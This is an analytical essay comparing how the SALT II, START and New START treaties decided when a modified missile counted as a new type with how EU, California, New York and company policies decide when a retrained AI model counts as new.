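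Throw-weight depends on distance, so the declared figure for a new type had to be at least the weight the missile could carry 11,000 kilometers, or 9,500 kilometers for a submarine missile. The government that built the missile calculated this figure by its own methods, but it had to assume full propellant tanks, a spherical Earth that does not rotate, and no air resistance on the reentry vehicle. It could count at most 1 percent of the propellant as left over in a solid-fueled stage, or 2 percent in a liquid-fueled one. Without these rules, it could have lowered the result by assuming an unfavorable direction of flight or a large reserve of fuel.

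The first seven test flights normally did not count toward a missile's official throw-weight, which let designers experiment. But an early test did count if its throw-weight exceeded the highest value from later tests by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. If the later tests reached 1,000 kilograms, an early test with 1,150 kilograms would not count, but one with 1,250 would set the missile's throw-weight. A government therefore could not show in early tests that its missile could carry a heavy load and then use much lighter loads in later tests to get a low official figure.

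Each side also had to give advance notice of two test flights of a new type, held at least 30 days apart. The flights had to take place in the year before the missile began to count toward the treaty's limits, or be among its last five tests before then, so the other side could have its ships and radars in position to observe a nearly finished missile.

For the SS-13, 5 percent of the declared throw-weight is 30 kilograms, so SALT II's limit would have been smaller than the 50-kilogram steps in which START recorded throw-weights. START's 21 percent would be 126 kilograms. START also barred both sides from raising the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent above its initial value.

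Even with better data, the two sides could disagree about what to include in the measurement. START counted a missile's last stage as throw-weight only if it released the reentry vehicles. Late in the talks, the Soviets insisted that the last stage of their SS-N-23 submarine missile did not do this, though the Americans had understood that it did. According to the American commentary on START's definitions (published by the Federation of American Scientists), the United States accepted the Soviet figure for that missile but reserved the right to contest such a figure for any later missile of similar design.

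### Two commissions

Each treaty sent disputes to a joint commission, where each government had to agree to any decision. SALT's Standing Consultative Commission could consider complaints and ambiguous cases, and work out procedures for matters such as dismantling weapons. The two sides gave it information voluntarily. If they disagreed, each kept its own interpretation.

The results depended on whether both sides wanted a settlement. They both did over the suspicious silos of the 1970s, but not over the SS-25. Humphrey counted three earlier cases that had taken seven years, three years, and two and a half years to resolve, and claimed that every important one had ended with the United States giving in.

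START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could not overrule a government either. But it could change technical procedures without formally amending the treaty, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. The later deadline for telemetry tapes was one such change. By 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had seats on the commission alongside Russia and the United States, and all five governments signed the agreement on weighing.

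Under START, if the other side challenged the declared throw-weight of a new missile, the declared figure stood until the commission settled the dispute. This favored the missile's owner, who might exaggerate the throw-weight so that the missile would qualify as a new type. But the exaggerated figure would also use up more of the owner's total throw-weight allowance and could raise the missile's minimum warhead count under the forty percent rule.

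If a government claimed that a missile was a new type because of its launch weight, it could not begin deploying the missile until the commission had agreed on how to weigh it. The other side could therefore have blocked deployment by rejecting every proposed method. Two days before they signed the treaty, the delegations promised to negotiate such methods in good faith and without artificial delay.

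No such default applied if one side suspected that a new missile exceeded the 106,000-kilogram limit for light missiles. That side could raise the matter in the commission, and the two sides could agree to weigh the missile, but the owner did not have to consent.

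## How did the START rule work in practice, and what replaced it?

The START rule held Russia's Topol-M, the successor to the SS-25, to one warhead. It did not stop Russia from developing the RS-24, which was probably the same missile with several warheads. START expired in December 2009, before Russia had to declare the figures that would have shown whether the RS-24 was a new type. Its 2010 replacement, New START, lowered the size thresholds for a new type to 3 percent, but much less depended on whether a missile counted as one.

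### The Topol-M falls just short

The Soviet Union began work on the Topol-M in the late 1980s as an improved SS-25, which Russians call the Topol, and Russia first tested it in December 1994. The table compares the two missiles. The dimensions and launch weights are those Russia declared under START, which Pavel Podvig published in *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), a post on his blog about Russian nuclear forces. The throw-weights come from Nikolai Sokov's *Modernization of Strategic Nuclear Weapons in Russia*.

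| Feature | SS-25 | Topol-M | Difference | Needed for a new type under START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | three | three | none | any change |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% |
| Length of first stage, as measured for new-type claims | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10%, or 5% with enough extra throw-weight |
| Diameter of first stage | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% |
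| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | 21% increase |

The Topol-M needed a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms to count as a new type, and it had 1,200. Its first stage had changed enough to meet the other half of the throw-weight test. By these figures it was a variant of the SS-25, as Podvig also says. Its treaty name, "RS-12M, Variant 2", also suggests this, since RS-12M was the Russian designation for the SS-25.

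Other treaty documents are less clear. The U.S. Department of State's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives the Topol-M its own entry under "Missile Type", next to the SS-25, and says that the parties would revise the list if necessary when one of them deployed a new type. A note in the START data says that governments would supply the special first-stage length when they declared a new type, and Russia had supplied one for the Topol-M. The "Missile Type" heading proves little, because the list combines two American missiles, the Minuteman II and III, in one entry. But the recorded throw-weight increase fell short of 21 percent by only 10 kilograms, and START recorded the throw-weights of existing missiles in 50-kilogram steps, so the real increase could have been 21 percent. The Topol-M was probably a variant, though these documents do not prove it.

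As a variant of the SS-25, the Topol-M was counted as carrying one warhead. It would normally have received the same count as a new type, because it was tested with one reentry vehicle. Russia could not raise the count afterward under either classification. The Topol-M's status mattered later, when Russia needed to show that another missile was different.

The Topol-M also went into service much faster than START's negotiators had expected. According to Sokov, Russia tested it only four times before deploying the first two missiles in December 1997, while the Soviet Union had usually tested a new missile 15 to 20 times. A missile deployed after four tests would not have reached the eighth flight test, the point at which flights normally began to count toward a new type's official throw-weight.

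### An undisputed new type

The same problem arose with the Bulava, a submarine missile that Russia declared as a new type. Nobody disputed the declaration, but Russia kept the Bulava in a launch canister, and START's data forms had no category for a submarine missile in a canister. In June 2005 the parties changed the forms and extended the canister rules to submarine missiles. US Mission Geneva's second *JCIC-XXVII* cable (2005) reproduces the documents.

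Russia declared the missile's data in stages, starting with its dimensions and launch weight. In January 2006 it also declared six warheads and a throw-weight of 1,150 kilograms, noting that flight tests would confirm the throw-weight.

The Americans had wanted to know sooner how Russia would arrive at these numbers. US Mission Geneva's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005), a leaked cable about a meeting that May, reports that Russia planned to skip the prototype stage. If it deployed the missile before the eighth flight test, the parties would have to agree on a way to determine throw-weight. The Americans wanted to start on this immediately, but the Russians replied that a proposal would be useless before the missile had flown. One Russian delegate complained that his government had declared the missile earlier than required and that "no good deed goes unpunished." The Americans stressed that they were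 not accusing Russia of anything. The definition of a new type had worked, but the accompanying procedures were designed for a longer test program than Russia planned.

### The RS-24

Russia first tested the RS-24, a MIRVed ICBM also known as the Yars, on May 29, 2007 (Sokov 2007, *Russia Tests Two New Missiles on the Same Day*). It tested the missile again in December, apparently with three warheads. Russia called the RS-24 a new missile, but if it was a Topol-M with a different front section, Russia could not legally test or deploy it with more than one warhead.

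The evidence suggests it was Topol-M. In Podvig's *RS-24 and Topol-M side by side* (2007), grainy pictures of the two missiles match once scaled to the same diameter, though he warned that this was not definitive proof. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) provides better evidence. It reports that Russia told the treaty's joint commission it had converted a Topol-M test launcher for the RS-24 by replacing cables and boxes of launch equipment. Russia also said that the RS-24's canister could be distinguished from others by a removable section painted red and a four-digit number on the side. A missile with substantially different dimensions would probably have needed more changes than these.

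Podvig saw only one realistic way for the RS-24 to qualify as new. If it had the Topol-M's first stage, which differed from the SS-25's by more than 5 percent, it needed a throw-weight of only 1,210 kilograms to be new compared with the SS-25. That was less than 1 percent more than the Topol-M's throw-weight.

The argument works only if the Topol-M was a variant, because START compared a new missile with every earlier type but not separately with each variant. If the Topol-M was a type, the RS-24 had to differ from it too, and because their first stages were identical, no increase in throw-weight would have been enough. Russia therefore benefited from the Topol-M being a variant. The Topol-M could gain 20 of the required 21 percent in throw-weight without counting as a new type, and the RS-24 could become one by adding the remaining 1 percent.

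Because the baseline was fixed, a designer could choose which small change crossed the threshold for a new type. An RS-24 with 10 kilograms more throw-weight than the Topol-M could have technically met START's definition without the significant engineering work that the definition was meant to require.

The baseline for the 21 percent increase may also have risen. American totals for 2005 imply a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms for each SS-25, possibly because the Topol-M, as a variant of the SS-25, had raised the figure for the whole type. If the increase had to be measured from that figure, the RS-24 needed a throw-weight of at least 1,452 kilograms to count as a new type.

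Published figures for the RS-24 do not settle the matter. CSIS's *RS-24 Yars (SS-27 Mod 2)* gives it a payload of 1,200 kilograms, too little in either case, and a launch weight of 49.6 tons, 9.98 percent above the SS-25's. It also gives the first stage a diameter of 2.0 meters, which would make the missile a new type regardless of its weight. But that may be the diameter of the canister. CSIS's *RT-2PM2 Topol-M (SS-27 Mod 1 “Sickle B”)* gives the Topol-M's first stage a diameter of 1.95 meters, which is the figure Russia declared for the canister of the silo version. Russia declared 1.86 meters for the stage itself.

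### A prototype until the treaty expired

Russia presented the RS-24 as a prototype, so it did not have to declare the missile's throw-weight right away. The RS-24 could remain a prototype until Russia deployed it or had tested it more than 20 times. In December 2007 the commander of Russia's missile forces expected about five more tests over about three years, according to Podvig's *Second test launch of RS-24 ICBM* (2007). That would have brought the total to seven tests and put deployment around the end of 2010, a year after START was due to expire.

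A prototype could be declared later, but it still had to qualify as a new type, because START defined a prototype as a missile of a new type. If the RS-24 could never have met the definition of a new type, even its first test with several warheads broke the treaty.

The United States nevertheless went along with the label. At the joint commission in December 2007, it agreed to procedures for the "RS-24 ICBM prototype" and accepted that the red section and the number were sufficient to identify its canister. Podvig had written that summer that Washington had apparently decided not to challenge the missile. This did not surprise him, since the Bush administration had no intention of extending START.

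American intelligence analysts seem to have taken a harsher view. According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear weapons, they always believed that the RS-24 was "just a fancy Topol M in violation of the START Treaty." The blog's evidence is that the Air Force's intelligence center calls the two missiles SS-27 Mod 1 and SS-27 Mod 2 and draws them as identical. The names and drawings show what the analysts thought about the hardware, but they are not a legal finding like Reagan's on the SS-25. Other outside experts also group the missiles together. *Russian ICBM Force Modernization*, by Hans Kristensen, described Russia's future ICBM force as mainly five variants of the SS-27.

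The RS-24 was probably a Topol-M with a new front section. It is less clear whether it violated START, because that could have depended on 10 kilograms that Russia never had to declare. START expired on December 5, 2009, and CSIS estimates that the RS-24 entered service in February 2010. In April 2010, Russia and the United States signed New START, which listed the RS-24 as an existing type.

### New START's 3 percent

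The official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, gives the new definition. A missile was a new type if it differed from every type declared earlier in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant in any stage
- the length of the missile without its front section, or of the first stage, by more than 3 percent
- the diameter of the first stage, by more than 3 percent

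The replacement rule dropped launch weight and throw-weight, the features that had caused the most trouble. The negotiators chose 3 percent to match the tolerance for inspectors' measurements. Under a lower threshold, a missile would have counted as a new type because of a difference that inspectors were supposed to ignore.

By this definition, the Topol-M would have been a new type compared with the SS-25, because it was 3.2 percent shorter without its front section and its first stage was 3.3 percent wider. It would also have been a new type under SALT II, because its throw-weight was 20 percent higher. It was probably only a variant under START, which had higher thresholds.

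The new definition also missed some large changes. A missile would still count as the old type if a government used lighter materials and better propellant to raise its throw-weight by two-thirds, as the Soviets had done between the SS-13 and the SS-25, but kept its dimensions within 3 percent of the original.

Because the definition left out weight, the parties needed less test data. They no longer shared telemetry from every flight test, only from an agreed number of launches. The U.S. Department of Defense's text of the telemetry annex allowed a government to use any method to deny the other side access to the signals from all its other launches.

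### Counting the warheads on each missile

The negotiators could accept such low thresholds because whether a missile was a new type no longer determined how many warheads it counted for. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the treaty counted the reentry vehicles actually on board each missile. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry.

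Suppose Russia had ten RS-24s, six with four warheads each and four with one each. If START had attributed four warheads to the type, the missiles would have counted as 40 warheads. Under New START they would have counted as 28. Adding a warhead to one of the missiles would have raised the total to 29, whether or not the missile was new. The dispute over the RS-24 would have mattered little under this rule, because Russia could have put three warheads on a Topol-M as long as it counted them.

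According to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, START treated every deployed launcher as if it contained a missile, while New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held one.

Classifying a missile as a new type still had some effects. A new type could start as a prototype, under much the same rules as in START, and a government had to give each prototype missile a unique identifier. Canisters for different types also had to be distinguishable. These rules helped the other side keep track of missiles, but they gave a government much less reason to argue over a difference of a few percent.

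The new count's drawback was that it ignored how many more warheads a missile could carry. In 2007 Podvig had expected the RS-24 to carry up to six. A missile that had room for six warheads but carried three counted as three, and no rule like START's forty percent rule set a minimum.

New START's warhead count depended on inspections. Under START, an analyst could multiply the number of launchers, which satellites could help to check, by the declared number of warheads for each type. Under New START, inspectors had to look inside a missile's front section to count its warheads, and they had not done so since March 2020. Mark Schneider, a longtime critic of the treaty, argued in *The INF Treaty and New START* (2026) that Russia could have added many warheads since then. He also reported a 2026 State Department assessment that Russia had probably exceeded the central limits more than once in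 the last few years. His larger estimate, that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western experts think, is much more speculative.

### After February 2026

The two governments extended New START in 2021 until February 5, 2026, the latest date the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, as the Russian International Affairs Council's *Don’t Trust and Don’t Verify. New Normality for New START* recounts. Schneider wrote in June 2026 that the United States had kept to the limits until the treaty expired and still appeared to be doing so.

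Voluntary restraint of this kind covers the number of weapons but does not preserve the treaty's definition of a new type or its procedures. The duties to exchange missile data and to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left the factory ended when New START expired. A separate 1988 agreement provides for advance notice of missile launches, but the notice gives the date and the launch and impact areas, not the missile's dimensions. Russia can now modify the RS-24 to any extent without having to tell the United States whether the result is a new type.

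Proposals for a replacement have concentrated on which countries and weapons to include. During his first term, President Trump sought a treaty with Russia and China that would cover all their nuclear weapons. *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, proposed a more modest step, with sample reports modeled on the New START data exchange for all five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Governments that reported their missiles by type would still have to decide when a modified missile needed a new entry, but no limit on warheads would depend on the decision.

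## When do today's AI rules treat a changed model as new?

The European Union treats a changed model as new when somebody other than its original developer retrains it using more than a third of the original training compute. The original developer can retrain the model as often as it likes without it counting as new. California requires a report on each "substantially modified" version of the most powerful models but lets developers decide which changes are substantial. New York is about to do much the same. The leading AI companies used to set numerical triggers for retesting a changed model, but they have replaced most of them with judgments about capability.

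Under nearly all these rules, a developer whose model counts as new has extra work and no extra rights, so developers have an incentive to present a changed model as a modification of an old one. Governments had the same incentive with missiles under SALT II, but usually not under START.

### When the original developer retrains

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. The Act does not specify when a changed model becomes a different one, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

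Under the guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

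The Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distill, compress and merge their models in ways that make it hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says the result is "never a new model." Read literally, this rule applies even if the later training takes more compute than the original run.

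The provider's duties last as long as the model does. The provider has to keep the technical documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. Compute also adds up over the model's life. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then spends another 2.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and, a year later, 1.3 × 10²⁴ on another round. It is still one model, but its total compute is now 10.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross that threshold.

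A model that counts as old does have one clear advantage, which is more time to comply. The duties of providers began on August 2, 2025, but a provider that had already put a model on the European market by then has until August 2, 2027. The Commission applies the later deadline to such a model throughout its life. A developer could therefore release a model in July 2025, improve it greatly through 2026 and keep the extra time, while a competitor that reached the same abilities with a fresh pre-training run would have had to comply at once. SALT II's cutoff date gave existing missiles a similar advantage, but only if changes to them stayed within the 5 percent limits, and the European rule has no such limit.

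### When somebody else retrains

The Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It did not want every company that fine-tunes a model to take on a provider's duties. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

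A threshold relative to the original model's training compute makes technical sense because a fixed limit would cover modest changes to large models but miss big changes to small ones. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (mostly the weights) times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. Training on the same data therefore takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. If a modifier retrains all the weights, the number of parameters stays the same, so the change in effect exceeds the one-third threshold when the new data contain more than a third as many tokens as the old.

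The modifier often does not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure, the Commission uses the minimum for the model's class instead. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fallback is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, because the original model is below the line for systemic risk. Three other companies then retrain all its weights on their own data.

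| Added data | Added compute | Share of the original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider under the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07% | no | no |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.7% | no | yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | yes | yes |

The company in the middle row made a change that is small by the main test, but it becomes a provider if it cannot find out or estimate how the original model was trained. The fallback threshold then applies, which in this example is 1/63 of the main threshold. The fallback will rarely be higher than the main threshold, because a model normally has to exceed the minimum for its class to be in that class.

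Secrecy about the SS-13's weight protected the missile's owner, the Soviet Union, but in the EU the original developer's secrecy about training compute hurts the modifier, who may not have chosen it. A modifier can avoid this problem by choosing a model whose developer publishes its training compute.

Measurement error matters less than it did for missiles. The guidelines accept estimates of compute within 30 percent. If both figures in the last row of the table were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 74 percent. But most fine-tuning is so far below a third that an error of this size would not change whether it meets the test. The European Commission wrote that few modifications might meet the test in 2025 and called it "primarily forward-looking." According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional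 circumstances."

The test's main weakness is that its threshold is relative, so it allows the most additional compute for the largest models. Someone who starts with a model trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could add 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider. That addition alone is more than the total compute at which California starts to regulate a model.

A modifier may also need very little compute to make a model more dangerous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier who overrides that training. The Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in systemic risk, might cover this case, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But a modifier who checks only the compute would conclude that they had no new duties.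 Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research center, examined how regulators could instead compare the behavior of the original and modified models.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that meets the one-third test must document only its own changes, publish a summary of the data it added, apply a copyright policy to those data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the testing and security duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen what such a large modification would do.

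Many companies fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the original developer's computers, which can make it unclear who the modifier is. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor, so this fine-tuning may count as the original developer's work and produce no new model.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who advises providers, had found the office very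 cooperative until then.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to July 18, 2026. This is probably a mistake, because the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the date as July 18, 2025.

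The Act has a separate test for AI systems, the finished products that contain a model. Under that test, a "substantial modification" can bring new duties without any training or other change to the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for low-risk use that someone later applies in a high-risk field.

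### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the two stages total 1.1 × 10²⁶.

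California's law applies to developers who have themselves used, or plan to use, that much compute, so it normally doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. It has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test. Its rule on changed models applies mainly to original developers, whereas the EU never treats a model as new when its original developer retrains it.

California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (law quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report describes the model and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model could help someone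 make a biological weapon.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" or give a percentage or amount of compute for it. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This is like an arms control treaty in which each side writes its own definition of a new type and promises to follow it. The requirement is a weak restraint on a developer whose definition covers only very large changes, but it lets outsiders compare what the developer does with what it published. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation.

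The legislature could have borrowed a definition from an older state law, mentioned in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, that requires developers to document their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI system. That law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, expressly including the results of fine-tuning and retraining. "Materially" is vague, but the definition at least makes performance the test. The definitions in SB 53 may improve, since the California Department of Technology must review them every year, according to the National Law Review.

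New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from one of these at a cost of more than $5 million, so a model with entirely new weights and little training compute could be covered because of the model it learned from. The bill did not make clear whether later fine-tuning counted toward the 10²⁶ operations.

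Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments that bring it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states will therefore probably treat a retrained model in much the same way, counting the later training toward the threshold and requiring a new report for a substantial modification.

California nearly adopted a numerical rule in 2024, but Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, that September. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, it would have been a "derivative" of the original. Because the compute threshold was a fixed amount, it equaled 30 percent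 of the operations used to train a 10²⁶-operation original, close to the European third, but only 3 percent for an original trained with ten times as many operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a 15 percent cutoff for a different purpose. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations without making clear whether fine-tuning counted toward it. They wanted regulators to count fine-tuning once it used more than 15 percent of the original compute.

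### What the companies promise

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The Code's section on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out two levels of testing. Developers run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. A trigger point can be an amount of training compute, a period of time, a stage of development or wider access for users.

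The heavier level is a full risk assessment, which a developer must complete before it first puts a model on the European market. It must repeat the assessment if later changes undermine its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, for example because further training has made the model much more capable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this second case as "a significant update" of an existing model. For their most capable models, developers must also update their report to the AI Office at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. They can reuse any earlier test results that are still valid.

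The Code therefore does much of what a new-type rule would do, without calling a changed model new. A developer may have to assess a model from the beginning several times, even if it legally remains the same model from its pre-training run to its retirement. The lighter evaluations serve as a middle category, like START's variants.

The companies' own safety policies are older than the Code, and the early versions had numbers. Most of the numbers were multiples of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms:

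- OpenAI's first policy, of December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.
- Google DeepMind's, of May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.
- Anthropic's, in its version of October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance reflected a fourfold increase, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The first version, a year earlier, had set three months.

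These thresholds were much looser than the EU's. A doubling adds 100 percent and a sixfold increase adds 500 percent, compared with the EU's 33 percent threshold for modifiers. The comparison is rough, since better algorithms raise effective compute without more operations. The time limits were meant to cover changes that compute measured badly. A few weeks of fine-tuning takes little compute, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind expected the effects to add up.

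Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so its baseline, unlike SALT II's, moved forward with every assessment. A moving baseline makes sense for a company deciding when to test again, because it needs to know whether its last test is out of date.

OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025. Its revised policy covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards do not address. That can include a minor update that turns out unexpectedly capable, or an unchanged model that OpenAI newly lets customers fine-tune. Google DeepMind removed its numerical thresholds in February 2025. Under its September 2025 policy, it reassesses a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. In February 2026, Anthropic reorganized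 its policy around published risk reports, due every three to six months, so it relies more on a regular schedule than the other two companies do.

The companies had good reason to stop counting compute if it no longer tracked capability well enough. But the new wording is harder to enforce. An outsider who knew the figures could have checked whether effective compute had doubled, whereas "materially better" depends on which tests the company runs and how it interprets the results. The companies can also rewrite these policies whenever they want, while a government would have needed the other side's consent to change SALT II's 5 percent limit.

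### Who gains when a model is new

The table compares the rules, with the date of each company's policy.

| Rule | What is measured | Threshold | Baseline | Consequence of being new | Does the developer gain or lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original developer | whether there is a new pre-training run | any new large run | the model's original large run | separate documentation; no extended deadline | loses |
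| EU, downstream modifier | added training compute | more than one third | the original model's compute, or the minimum for its class | the modifier becomes a provider | the modifier loses; the original developer may gain |
| EU Code of Practice | changes in risk; time | no number for risk; six months for the most capable models | the last assessment or report | full assessment or updated report | loses |
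| California, SB 53 | the developer's own criteria | "substantially modified" | the existing frontier model | transparency report | loses a little |
| New York, RAISE (from 2027) | largely as in SB 53 | largely as in SB 53 | largely as in SB 53 | similar report | loses a little |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | time | three to six months | the last risk report | new risk report | loses |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | capability and conditions of use | plausible chance of a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | existing safeguards | new evaluation | loses |
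| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | capability | meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | the earlier version | new assessment | loses |

The burdens of having a model treated as new vary greatly. A transparency report takes a large developer little extra work, especially since it usually publishes a similar document with each release. A full risk assessment can delay a release. For a small company that modifies a model with systemic risk, becoming a provider could cost more than the modification itself, which gives it a strong reason to keep its changes below the one-third threshold.

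Developers often want the public to think a model is new, since a new name attracts customers. None of these rules depends on the name, so a company can advertise an update as a new model and still treat it as the old one under the AI Act. The Soviet position was harder to maintain, because Moscow also had to call the SS-25 an SS-13 in public.

The only developer likely to gain is the original one, when a modifier passes the one-third test and takes on most of the responsibility for the modified model. The two companies would have opposite interests in the count, and each would hold one of the two figures, the original developer for the original training and the modifier for what it added.

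## What could be measured in a model as length and weight are in a missile?

No single measurement of an AI model does what length and weight did for missiles. The best way to find out whether one model came from another is to compare their parameters, which works even after heavy retraining. But two models with closely related parameters can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and only tests of their abilities and behavior can reveal that difference. Developers can change the results of such tests far more easily than a government could change the length of a missile.

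### Five useful properties

The features listed in SALT II and START suited a treaty for five reasons:

- There were only a few of them.
- They were physical, so a correct measurement gave the same result whoever made it.
- Changing them was expensive, because a longer or wider stage needs engineering work and flight tests.
- The other side could observe or estimate them from outside.
- They had some connection to military value, since a larger missile can carry more.

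Few of the features had all five properties. Length was easy to see but a poor guide to payload, while throw-weight was a good guide to payload but hard to see. The list worked as a whole because a designer who wanted a much more powerful missile would usually have had to change at least one of the listed features.

Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that the criterion for deciding which modified AI models to regulate should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not overly inclusive. The table rates the main candidates by the missile standard. Software has no length, so "physical" here means a fixed property of the model that has the same value whoever measures it.

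| Candidate | Few numbers? | Fixed property? | Expensive to change? | Observable from outside? | Connected to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | yes | no, it describes how the developer made the model | yes, but easy to keep low | no | weakly |
| Architecture and parameter count | yes | yes | usually | only if the weights are public | weakly |
| Distance between old and new weights | yes | yes | no | only if the weights are public | hardly |
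| Capability scores | yes, if grouped | no, they depend on the test | sometimes | yes, for anyone who can use the model | strongly |
| Safety behavior | no | no, it depends on the questions | no | partly | strongly |
| Tools and surrounding software | no | no | no | partly | often strongly |

### Training compute

Compute is attractive because it is a single number that developers can easily calculate. Williams and colleagues add that a compute threshold would mostly affect the developers with the most resources. They object that it misses changes that raise risk but take little compute, that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that a developer can stop training just below it. These objections apply about equally whether the threshold is an absolute amount or a share of the compute used in the original training.

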